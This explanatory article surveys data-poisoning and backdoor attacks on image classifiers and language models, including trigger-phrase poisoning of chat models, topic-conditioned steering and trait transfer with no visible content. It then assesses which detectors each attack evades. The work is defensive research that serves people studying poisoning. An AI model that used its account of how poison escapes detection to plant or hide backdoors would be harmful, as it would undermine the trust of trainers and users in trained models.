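# Testing detectors of poisoned training data when the attack is unknown, and the value of a detector that catches only some attacks

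## What is a poisoned-data detector, and what is the defender not told?

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It is possible because people who train machine-learning models rarely make all the data themselves. They collect text from the public web, pay crowd workers to label pictures, download datasets uploaded by strangers, or have another model write examples, and somebody else can tamper with the data at each of these points. A poisoned-data detector gives each training example (or a whole dataset) a suspicion score without being told which examples are poisoned. The trainer can then inspect or delete the most suspicious data.

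Detectors look for traces that attacks tend to leave, such as a label that does not fit its picture or an odd string that keeps appearing. Different attacks leave different traces, so a detector may find nearly all the poison from one attack and do no better than chance on another. Such a detector is a *partial detector*. The defender does not know which attack to expect, so it is not obvious whether a partial detector is worth running.

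The most familiar kind of poisoning plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic image example in *BadNets*, using 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. They copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so it would have passed a routine accuracy check. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

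In text, the trigger can be a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of examples: ordinary requests with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired harmful questions ending in a trigger phrase with compliant answers. With enough poisoned examples, the model answered harmful questions that ended in the trigger but still refused the others, including most of those that ended in a similar phrase.

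### The attack families

An *attack family* is a group of attacks that plant behaviour in a model in the same way and so leave similar traces in the data. For a language model, the equivalent of the label is the response the model learns to give.

| Attack family | What the attacker changes in the data |
|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Both the input and its label |
| Clean-label | Only the input; the label stays correct |
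| Label-only | Only the label; every input stays as collected |
| Input-specific trigger | The input, with a different alteration in each example |
| Trigger phrase (text) | A fixed string in the text, followed by the output the attacker wants |
| Topic-conditioned steering (text) | The answers to prompts on one subject, with no fixed string |
| No visible content (text) | Details of wording or numbers that never mention the planted trait |

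The rows overlap because an attack with input-specific triggers can either change the labels or leave them unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies image attacks separately by trigger and by treatment of labels.

A clean-label attack can fail because the labels are correct. If a picture of a bird is labelled "bird", the model can learn from the bird and ignore the patch. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put a patch on correctly labelled pictures, and even at 25% poisoning the attack passed 50% success for only one class. They therefore distorted each picture slightly before adding the patch. A person still sees a bird, but the bird is hard for the model to recognise, so the patch is easier to learn.

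In a label-only attack, the attacker changes only labels, so no training picture carries the trigger. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, trained a model with an ordinary backdoor and recorded how its parameters moved during training. They then searched for wrong labels on clean pictures that would push a new model along a similar path. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, changing 1,000 labels made the attack succeed 99.4% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures by 1.8%.

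With an input-specific trigger, there is no common patch to find. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) define this family as attacks that give any two different inputs different triggers. In their version, a neural network hides a short string in each picture as faint noise that depends on the picture. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes another attack, WaNet, which warps each image slightly.

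Attackers have more options with text because the trigger can be a topic, however the user words it. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) paired ordinary questions about Joe Biden with subtly negative answers. Only 52 such examples, 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers on that topic from 0% to 40%.

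Poison with no visible content grew out of an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which one model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues number sequences. A second model, trained on that output, sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and that paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that carried over between different models and survived all 11 of the data-level defences they tried. Such an attack doesn't need a trigger. The model can have the trait without one, which makes the attack poisoning without a backdoor.

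### Examples, datasets and models

People use "detection" for three jobs. The first is to find which examples are poisoned, which produces a ranked list. The second is to decide whether a dataset is poisoned, which produces one answer for the whole dataset. The third is to decide whether a trained model has a backdoor, in which case the defender examines the model and may never see the training data. Poisoned-data detectors do the first two jobs. Model inspection is a separate and larger field. In *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% act after training and less than 5% act purely before it.

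Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Some examples will rank as the most suspicious even in a clean dataset, so a list of them is not evidence of an attack. A thousand product reviews might each be slightly too kind to one company, and the collection could look wrong even though a reader could not fairly single out any one review. Poisoned data also does not guarantee a backdoored model. When Souly and colleagues planted only 100 poisoned documents in a model's training text, the attack failed. A model can also have a backdoor when its training data was clean because, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, an attacker can edit the model's weights directly.

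### How to score a detector

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. The detector scores all 1,000, and the trainer picks a threshold and flags every example that scores above it. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean examples that are flagged. Both depend on the threshold, as these invented figures show.

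| Threshold | Poisoned flagged (of 10) | Clean flagged (of 990) | TPR | FPR | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 10 | 50% | 1% | 33% |
| Looser | 8 | 99 | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Very loose | 10 | 495 | 100% | 50% | 2% |

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC*, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores above a random clean one, with ties counted as half:

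AUC = P(p > c) + ½ P(p = c)

where p is the score of the poisoned example and c that of the clean one. Ten poisoned and 990 clean examples make 9,900 pairs. If the poisoned example has the higher score in 9,000 of them and the two tie in 100, the AUC is 9,050 / 9,900, or about 0.91. Chance is 0.5.

Ties matter in practice. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested a detector that counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label. This count can take only 21 values across 50,000 pictures, so many pictures tie. On one label-only attack, the detector had an AUC of 0.546 or 0.967, depending on which network computed the features used to find the neighbours. An AUC therefore applies only to a particular combination of detector, features, attack and data. Because it averages over every threshold, it can also be high even when most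 of the flagged pictures are clean.

The last column of the table matters because even a low FPR can produce many false flags. On 50,000 clean examples, an FPR of 1% means 500 false flags. If the same dataset also held 100 poisoned examples and the detector caught every one, five flags in six would still be wrong. Turner and colleagues ran a crude experiment of this kind. They put 100 poisoned pictures in a training set of 50,000 and used a classifier trained on clean data to rank the pictures by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 most suspicious pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which is a TPR of 20% at an FPR of roughly 0.6%. A reviewer going through those 300 would find one poisoned picture in every 15, compared with one in 500 if the pictures were chosen at random. The detector therefore helped a great deal, even though it missed about 80 of the poisoned pictures.

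The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Turner and colleagues count only inputs from outside the target class, because a model that labels a bird as a bird may simply be correct. Even then, the rate can stay above zero after the poison is removed. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct labels and showed it dogs with the trigger added. It labeled 6.1% of them as cats, because models confuse dogs with cats anyway. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%.

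Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is a great deal of text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported that much less might be enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. At every size they tested, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that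 a model reads).

Poisoned documents are so rare here that a detector with a low FPR can still flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If its clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,700 tokens each, there were about 155 million of them. An FPR of 1% would then mean flagging about 1.5 million clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

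The finding has limits. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The constant count also does not hold for every family of attacks. Draganov and colleagues used poison with no visible content and found that its share of the data mattered, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

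### What the defender lacks

Calculating any rate in the table above requires knowing which ten examples are poisoned. Researchers know because they planted them. The defender in Dey and Islam sees only the training pictures and their labels. Real defenders may have more information, but each piece of information a defender lacks rules out some detection methods.

The defender is not told the *trigger*, so they cannot simply search for it. Many defences try to reconstruct the trigger or locate it across pictures. Li and colleagues argue that these defences succeeded mainly because earlier attacks put the same trigger in every poisoned picture.

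The defender also doesn't know the *target*, the label or behaviour that the attacker is after, and knowing it would only partly help. Dey and Islam studied a label-only attack meant to make the model call trucks deer. Of the 1,500 changed labels, 1,209 were changed to "deer". A defender who had guessed the target and checked only the pictures labelled "deer" would have missed nearly a fifth of the poison.

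The defender is also not told the *poisoned fraction*. SPECTRE, one of the stronger published detectors, uses the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to delete, and Dey and Islam object that no defender has that number. A guess could be off by several orders of magnitude, because the attacks above range from 0.00016% of the training tokens to datasets in which Draganov and colleagues poisoned every example. A detector relying on a wrong guess would either leave poison in the data or delete too many good examples.

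A *trusted clean sample* would give the detector something to compare against. Turner and colleagues ranked pictures using a classifier trained on 1,024 examples known to be clean. Abad and colleagues call access to such a sample a standard assumption in the literature, while Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to one among the practical constraints on a defence. A patient person could assemble the sample by hand if the poison consists of pictures with wrong labels, but if the poison has no visible content, it is hard to see how reading the examples could show that they are clean.

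Finally, the defender does not know *whether there was any attack*. If there was none, the TPR is undefined and every flag is false. The detector with an FPR of 1% still marks 500 of 50,000 good examples for deletion. Abad and colleagues complain that researchers report too little about how defences behave on unpoisoned datasets, which are presumably most of the datasets a detector will be run on.

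## What does each kind of detector look for, and which attacks leave that trace?

Many detectors begin by training a network on the suspect data, poison included. The defender uses this network to compute a *representation* of each example, then discards the network. A representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's late layers computes on the way to a prediction. An image of a plane with one altered pixel is almost the same as the original image, but their representations can be far apart if the network has learned to use that pixel.

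### Poison that stands apart within its class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for the direction in which its representations vary most. They take all the examples with one label, subtract the class average R̄ from each representation R(x), and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of that matrix, v, is the direction of greatest variation. The suspicion score of example i is its squared projection on v:

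sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender scores the examples in every class, deletes the highest-scoring ones from each, and trains a new network on the rest. The defender has to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, because the number deleted from each class is 1.5 times that bound.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that 5% of the pictures labelled "bird" are planes with a trigger. Along v, the clean pictures average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the planes are at 12. The class average is then 0.6, so a typical clean picture scores about 1 and a plane scores (12 − 0.6)², or about 130. The defender can find v without knowing which pictures are planes because the planes raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 7.8. Similarly, when Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to the birds of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the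 class rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

The method therefore assumes that poison stretches the class more than anything natural does. If clean bird pictures differ more between close-ups and distant shots, with a variance of 10, then v will follow that difference and the planes will get ordinary scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

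where the μs are the group averages, ε is the poisoned fraction of the class, and σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold. At 1% they have to be about 24 apart. The method may still work below that, but rare poison clearly makes its job harder.

Clean-label attacks can remove the gap between poisoned and clean pictures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one that keeps the trigger out of the training pictures, and its poisoned pictures are barely separated from the clean ones in the target class. For most pairs of classes, the spectral signatures detector found none of the 100 poisoned pictures, even when given the target class in advance.

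Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, set out to remove the natural stretch. They first reduce the representations to k dimensions. Next they estimate the average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples, using an estimator that tolerates a certain fraction of corrupted data. They then *whiten* every representation h, which means rescaling it so that clean data vary equally in all directions:

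h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (hᵢ − μ̂)

In the bird example, whitening shrinks the variance between close-ups and distant shots from 10 to 1. The planes remain 12 units away and now account for the largest variation.

SPECTRE also changes the score, because an attacker can split a trigger. In a two-way pixel attack, half of the poisoned pictures carry one altered pixel and the other half carry a different one, and the attacker uses both pixels together once the model is in service. The poison then no longer lies along one main direction. A two-way split hid most of the poison from the original spectral method. Hayase and colleagues use a score that weighs several directions at once:

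τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1) )

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, poison included. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length of h̃ᵢ divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. They set α to 4. In one test with 250 poisoned pictures and a two-way trigger, scoring by squared length left 69 of them in the data, scoring by the top direction alone left 97, and scoring with α = 4 left 30.

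This increases sensitivity but requires more assumptions. The estimator's guarantee applies to clean data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the estimator needs many examples per dimension. CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 pictures per class and the representations had 4,096 dimensions, so they are first reduced to k dimensions. If k is too small, the reduction may discard the direction that reveals the poison. If it is too large, the clean data no longer behave like a Gaussian. Hayase and colleagues choose the k that gives the highest average score after removing the suspects. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists SPECTRE among the detectors that need a reserved clean sample, but SPECTRE's algorithm doesn't take one. It estimates the clean covariance from the mixed data, which is why the estimator has to be robust. Whitening can't separate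 poisoned from clean representations if an attack leaves them in the same place.

*Activation clustering* looks for a separate group of activations instead of a direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reason that a network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. The activations of the last hidden layer should reflect this difference. They take those activations for one class, reduce their dimensions, and split them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

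K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to judge them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest several tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a small cluster is suspicious if it is no larger than the share of the class that the defender thinks an attacker could poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. A score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poison, and the smaller cluster is the suspect.
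- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the cluster. If more of the examples go to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poison, and that other class is probably where the pictures came from.

The reclassification test depends on wrong labels. If the poison consists of correctly labelled birds, the new network should classify them as birds, so the test would mark the cluster as clean. The other two tests could still work on clean-label poison if the trigger changes the activations enough to form a cluster. A subtle trigger may not change them enough. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures, which can leave poisoned and clean representations too close together to separate.

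Too much poison also defeats these methods, and a modest share of a dataset can be a large share of one class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 by adding a patch to 5,000 pictures from other classes and labeling them all as the target class. That class had 5,000 clean pictures, so half of it was then poison. Tamang's version of activation clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and it flagged nothing. Spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545 on the same data. They may have failed because, when half of a class is poison, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it along v.

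Researchers still use these early detectors as baselines. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares a new detector with both 2018 methods, and Dey and Islam (2026) ran both methods and SPECTRE. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also includes both 2018 methods, documented on its *art.defences.detector.poison* pages. Its defaults for spectral signatures are an expected poison share of 33% and a multiplier of 1.5, so a user who keeps these defaults would delete about half of every class.

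### Labels that the neighbours contradict

If an attacker relabels a truck as a deer, the picture will still look like a truck. *Neighbour disagreement* is the neighbour count described earlier, divided by k to give example i a score between 0 and 1:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ], summed over the k nearest neighbours j

The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. If 19 of a truck's 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "truck" and one is labelled "deer", the truck scores 0.95 when it is labelled "deer" and 0.05 when it is labelled correctly. Dey and Islam trace the idea to an old rule for cleaning up nearest-neighbour classifiers. They use a threshold of 0.5, so they delete an example when most of its neighbours have a different label.

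They also test a version that compares each example with class averages instead of individual neighbours:

p(i) = max_c (fᵢ · μ_c) − fᵢ · μ_{yᵢ}

where fᵢ is the example's feature vector and μ_c is the average for class c, both scaled to length 1. The score is zero if the assigned class is already the best match, and it grows with the advantage of some other class.

Both versions assume that the poisoned labels are wrong and that most labels nearby are right. Label-only and dirty-label attacks do produce wrong labels, but whether most nearby labels are right depends on the features. A network trained on the poisoned data may have learned to place relabelled trucks among the deer, and Dey and Islam got much better results with features from a network trained without those labels. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, however, need features from a network trained on the poisoned data.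 They use labels only to sort examples into classes, then look within each class for a structure that may exist only because the network has learned the backdoor.

Some wrong labels are also hard to spot whatever features the detector uses. Before running their attacks, Dey and Islam found 265 images of dogs that could be relabelled "cat" and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbours, but no images of trucks that could be relabelled "deer" in the same way.

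A detector that looks for examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels misses most clean-label attacks, because a picture of a bird with a patch added is still labelled "bird", like its neighbours. *Feature collision* is an exception. The attacker keeps the label correct but alters the picture until the network represents it like a picture of another class, so its neighbours in the feature space carry that other class's label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes a nearest-neighbour defence built for these attacks. Whether this detector will work therefore depends on the kind of clean-label attack.

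### Examples that the network learns at an unusual pace

The *loss* on an example measures how badly the network predicts its label. For a classifier it is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the label. The loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. An example's *loss trajectory* is its loss recorded after each epoch, or pass through the training data.

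A network can learn a bright patch more quickly than it learns what birds look like, so poisoned examples may have an unusually low loss early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, looks for this low loss. But poison with a label that conflicts with the picture could be slow to learn. Alex and colleagues found both patterns in CIFAR-10. They also found a mixture, in which poison from Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a carefully optimised trigger, had a higher loss than clean examples until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that. A detector that looks only for fast learning or only for slow learning would miss some of these attacks.

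Their detector, BaDLoss, therefore compares whole trajectories. The defender puts about 250 examples known to be clean into the training set and trains for a short time. Each remaining example has a trajectory s, a list of its losses by epoch, and its score rises with its distance from the most similar clean trajectories g:

score = Σ ln(‖s − g‖₂ + δ), summed over the k nearest clean trajectories

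The small constant δ prevents taking the logarithm of zero. An example with a high score counts as suspicious, whether the network learned it too quickly or too slowly.

BaDLoss relies on the network learning poisoned examples in an unusual pattern, and on the clean sample covering the normal patterns. A clean picture of a rare bird, taken from an odd angle, may also be slow to learn, and 250 clean examples may include nothing like it, so the detector could flag it by mistake. The detector would miss an attack whose examples are learned at the same pace as ordinary ones. It is unclear which families of attack do this, because the pace depends on how easy a particular trigger is to learn, and that varies within a family. Attacks with input-specific triggers seem most likely to, since the network has to learn something more complicated than a fixed patch.

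Gao and colleagues use the same trajectories differently. When they plotted the losses of clean and poisoned examples over time, the two groups overlapped too much to separate. Their detector, Telltale, first discards the part of each trajectory from before the network has settled. It then converts the rest into a *frequency spectrum*, which records how much of the movement is slow drift and how much is rapid fluctuation. (This is unrelated to the "spectral" in spectral signatures, which refers to the directions of variation in a class.) Two examples with the same average loss can have quite different spectra if one fluctuates at every epoch and the other stays steady.

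Telltale then groups the spectra with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that connects points in dense regions and leaves isolated points as outliers. Unlike k-means with k = 2, DBSCAN can return a single cluster when the data are clean, and it does so without a trusted sample. The method relies on the network learning the backdoor as a second task, which is assumed to make the losses of poisoned examples fluctuate differently late in training. Since a loss doesn't require classes, Gao and colleagues could also apply the method to text, audio and models that predict numbers. An attack would defeat it by making the losses of poisoned examples fluctuate like those of clean ones.

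### Training that drives poisoned and clean examples apart

A defender can also change the training so that it creates a difference between clean and poisoned examples. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a small sample of clean inputs, the *base set*, and trains a network in two opposing steps. One step lowers the loss on the base set, and the other raises the same loss on the whole training set, both clean and poisoned.

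For an ordinary picture of a bird, the two steps roughly cancel out. The first step improves the network on birds in the base set and on similar birds in the training set, and then the second step pushes the loss on those training birds up again. Nothing in the base set looks like a bird with a trigger, so only the second step has much effect on a picture of one. Its loss, which is used as its suspicion score, ends up high.

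If the poison is rare, or if the network learns it at about the same speed as clean data, the step that raises the loss overwhelms the step that lowers it. Clean examples then end up with high losses too, and the two groups can't be separated. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues nest one such procedure inside another. The inner one picks out the examples most likely to be poisoned, and the outer one raises the loss only on those, so far fewer clean examples end up with high losses by mistake.

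ASSET relies on the base set being clean and on poisoned examples differing from it in a way that affects the chosen loss. It does not need labels for the base set, so a defender can use it on unlabelled data. However, any version that computes its loss from inputs alone can't find poison that changes only the labels. Gao and colleagues found that ASSET failed on *source-specific* backdoors, in which the trigger works only on inputs from one class, such as stop signs but not yield signs. They also found that it flagged far too many examples when the dataset was clean.

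### Traces in text

Much language-model training data has no fixed classes. An example may be a question and a free-form answer, so a detector has no class such as "bird" to search for a strange direction or a small cluster. Detectors for text usually look at the words in the prompt or the response.

The simplest trace is an unusual word count. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) proposes a defence that counts word frequencies in the fine-tuning data to identify the trigger. Where examples do have labels, a defender can test whether a word appears with one label suspiciously often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, mention a detector that uses z-scores for this. The usual formula is

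z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label in question, and p₀ is the share of all examples with that label.

In one of their experiments, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. If half of all reviews were negative and the signature appeared in 50, all labelled negative, its z-score would be about 7.1. Ordinary words can score nearly as high. If "dreadful" appeared in 50 reviews and 47 of them were negative, its z-score would be 6.2. A defender who deleted every review containing a high-scoring word would therefore lose a lot of good data.

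Detectors that use word counts rely on a repeated string with a strong link to some output. They are less reliable when the trigger is a combination of common words or a sentence structure, because each word can look normal on its own. It is harder to say whether they would catch topic-conditioned steering. In the Joe Biden attack, the name recurred, but it would also recur in clean data about him.

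ONION, a detector from 2021, looks for words that don't belong. It removes one word at a time and uses the language model GPT-2 to measure the text's *perplexity*, roughly how poorly the model predicts the text. A word is suspicious if removing it makes the rest much easier to predict. This catches a stray "GF" in the middle of a sentence, but not a trigger phrase that reads naturally. Chen, Zhang and colleagues still used ONION as a baseline in 2025, with a threshold of zero. At that setting, any word whose removal lowers perplexity at all counts as suspicious. Most ordinary sentences probably contain such a word, which would explain why ONION flagged more than half of the clean examples.

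A defender can also ask a language model to rate how likely it is that someone tampered with each example, and use the rating as the suspicion score. Many examples will tie on a scale from 1 to 10, but the defender can reduce ties by asking a yes-or-no question and using the probability the model assigns to "yes". Such a judge can take meaning into account, so it could flag an answer that is oddly hostile or that complies with a request that should have been refused. But the evidence must be visible within a single example, as it is when a trigger phrase is followed by gibberish. A mildly negative answer about a politician may not be enough, because an honest critic could have written it. Poison with no visible content gives a judge even less evidence.

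RFTC, a two-stage detector by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, looks for repetition among the responses instead. In a translation dataset, for instance, the poisoned examples might all end with "Get out of my way!"

The first stage compares each response with the output of a *reference model*, a smaller model that already performs the task. It splits the response into short sentences and calculates the share of word pairs in each that also appear in the reference output. The lowest share becomes the confidence score for the whole response. In the example, most of the translation resembles the reference, but the added sentence doesn't. Because the score is the minimum, the matching sentences can't raise it. Examples with a confidence below 10% go to the second stage. Many of them will be clean, because a correct translation can use different words from the reference.

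The second stage converts each remaining response to a *TF-IDF* vector, which gives a high weight to words that are frequent in that response but rare elsewhere. K-means then divides the vectors into as many as ten clusters. For each cluster c, the detector calculates the average distance from its centre:

D_c = (1/n_c) Σ ‖vᵢ − μ_c‖, summed over the n_c responses in the cluster

It treats the cluster with the largest D_c as clean and flags all the others, because responses containing the same planted sentence should lie closer together than clean translations of unrelated sentences.

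This rule keeps only the most scattered cluster, so it also removes data from clean datasets, including 9.4% of one question-answering dataset. It could also remove polite refusals from a chat dataset, because they legitimately repeat the same few phrases. If an attacker plants gibberish that differs from one document to the next, as a variant of the attack by Souly and colleagues might, the poison will be the most scattered cluster and the detector could keep it as clean.

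Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the first stage, which is that it suits tasks with a fairly fixed answer, such as translation. Two good essays on the same question may share hardly any word pairs, so comparing a model's essay with a reference model's does little to show whether either model is poisoned.

### Predicted strengths and gaps

The tables below show predictions derived from each detector's assumptions, not test results. "Present" means the attack should leave the trace the detector looks for, "absent" means it should not, and "uncertain" means the answer depends on the particular attack. A trace can be present but too weak to find. The dirty-label column assumes that the trigger is fixed and that poisoned examples are a minority of the target class. The neighbour-disagreement row assumes that the features come from a network that never learned the suspect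 labels.

**Images**

| Detector | Dirty-label | Clean-label | Label-only | Input-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Present | Uncertain; absent if representations overlap | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| SPECTRE | Present, even with a split trigger | Uncertain; absent if representations overlap | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Activation clustering | Present | Uncertain; reclassification test fails | Uncertain | Uncertain |
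| Neighbour disagreement | Present | Absent, except for feature collision | Present, unless the two classes look alike | Present only if the attacker changes labels |
| BaDLoss (loss trajectories) | Present | Present if the network relies on the trigger | Present if wrong labels are slow to learn | Uncertain |
| Telltale (frequency of loss changes) | Present | Present if the network relies on the trigger | Uncertain | Uncertain |
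| ASSET (opposed training steps) | Present | Present if the trigger affects the loss | Absent if the loss ignores labels | Present if the trigger affects the loss |

**Text**

| Detector | Trigger phrase | Topic-conditioned steering | No visible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Present | Uncertain | Absent |
| ONION (perplexity) | Present for odd words, absent for natural phrases | Absent | Absent |
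| Language model as judge | Present if the output looks wrong | Uncertain | Absent |
| RFTC (distances between responses) | Present if the planted output repeats | Uncertain; absent if the answers vary | Absent |
| Telltale (frequency of loss changes) | Present | Uncertain | Uncertain |

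## Could one detector work against every attack?

If an attacker can make poison that looks like any part of the clean data, no detector can beat chance against all of it. The proof is short. Divide the clean examples into kinds, such as close-ups of birds, distant shots of birds and so on. Let Q_k be the distribution of kind k and w_k its share of the clean data, so that the clean distribution as a whole is

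P = Σ w_k Q_k, where the w_k add up to 1

The attacker picks one kind and draws all the poison from it. The defender uses a *fixed score*, which depends only on the example and not on the rest of the dataset. Let AUC_k be the detector's AUC against poison of kind k. An AUC is an average over random poisoned examples, and the average over a mixture is the weighted average over its parts. Therefore

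Σ w_k AUC_k = AUC of P against P = 0.5

The last step holds because both examples in each pair now come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score higher. With ties counted as half, that probability is exactly 0.5. A detector that is above chance on one kind must therefore be below chance on at least one other.

The same reasoning works at any threshold, where the weighted average of the TPRs equals the FPR:

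Σ w_k TPR_k = FPR

Suppose there are 100 kinds of equal size and a detector flags everything of kind 1 and nothing else. Its FPR is 1%, and its TPR is 100% if the poison is of kind 1 and 0% otherwise. Its AUC is 0.995 on kind 1 and 0.495 on each of the others, so its average AUC is (0.995 + 99 × 0.495)/100 = 0.5. The detector is nearly perfect on one kind and only 0.005 below chance on the rest, so the rule allows very useful partial detectors. But each further kind it covers adds one percentage point to the FPR, and a detector that covers all 100 flags the whole dataset.

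Poison is harder to catch when it looks like a more common kind of clean data. No term in the sum is negative, so TPR_k can be at most FPR/w_k. A detector with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 5% of the poison that looks like a kind making up 20% of the clean data, but it could catch all of the poison that looks like a kind making up 0.01%.

### What the argument leaves out

Poison also has to change the model, and extra pictures of ordinary birds labelled "bird" won't plant a backdoor. An attacker who wants a yellow square to mean "speed limit" needs pictures of other signs with yellow squares on them, mislabelled as "speed limit", and clean data contain almost none. This can force the attacker to use examples that are rare in clean data, which a detector can catch with few false positives.

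The defender still has to know what kind of trigger to look for, because there are countless possible triggers and a detector that flagged everything rare would also flag rare clean examples.

Some poison also changes the model without being rare. The Joe Biden attack described earlier changed only how common mildly negative answers about him were. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes poisoned records of network traffic that an anomaly detector could hardly separate from clean ones, even though the detector had learned from clean data. But an attacker may need more poisoned examples if they have to blend in. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), a clean-label version of a patch attack needed more of them to have a similar effect.

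The argument also assumes a fixed score, but many real detectors compute their scores from the whole dataset, so the scores can change with what the attacker adds. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples should contain about 100 of each kind, and an attacker adds 100 more of kind 37. That kind's count normally varies by about 10, so a defender who knows the right proportions will notice 200, but still can't tell which half is poison. In a dataset of a million, where the count varies by about 100, the same addition would look like chance.

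### Tests of a whole dataset

Statisticians have long studied this problem as *goodness-of-fit testing*, which checks whether a sample came from a particular distribution. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that no such test can be sensitive to every kind of departure from that distribution at once.

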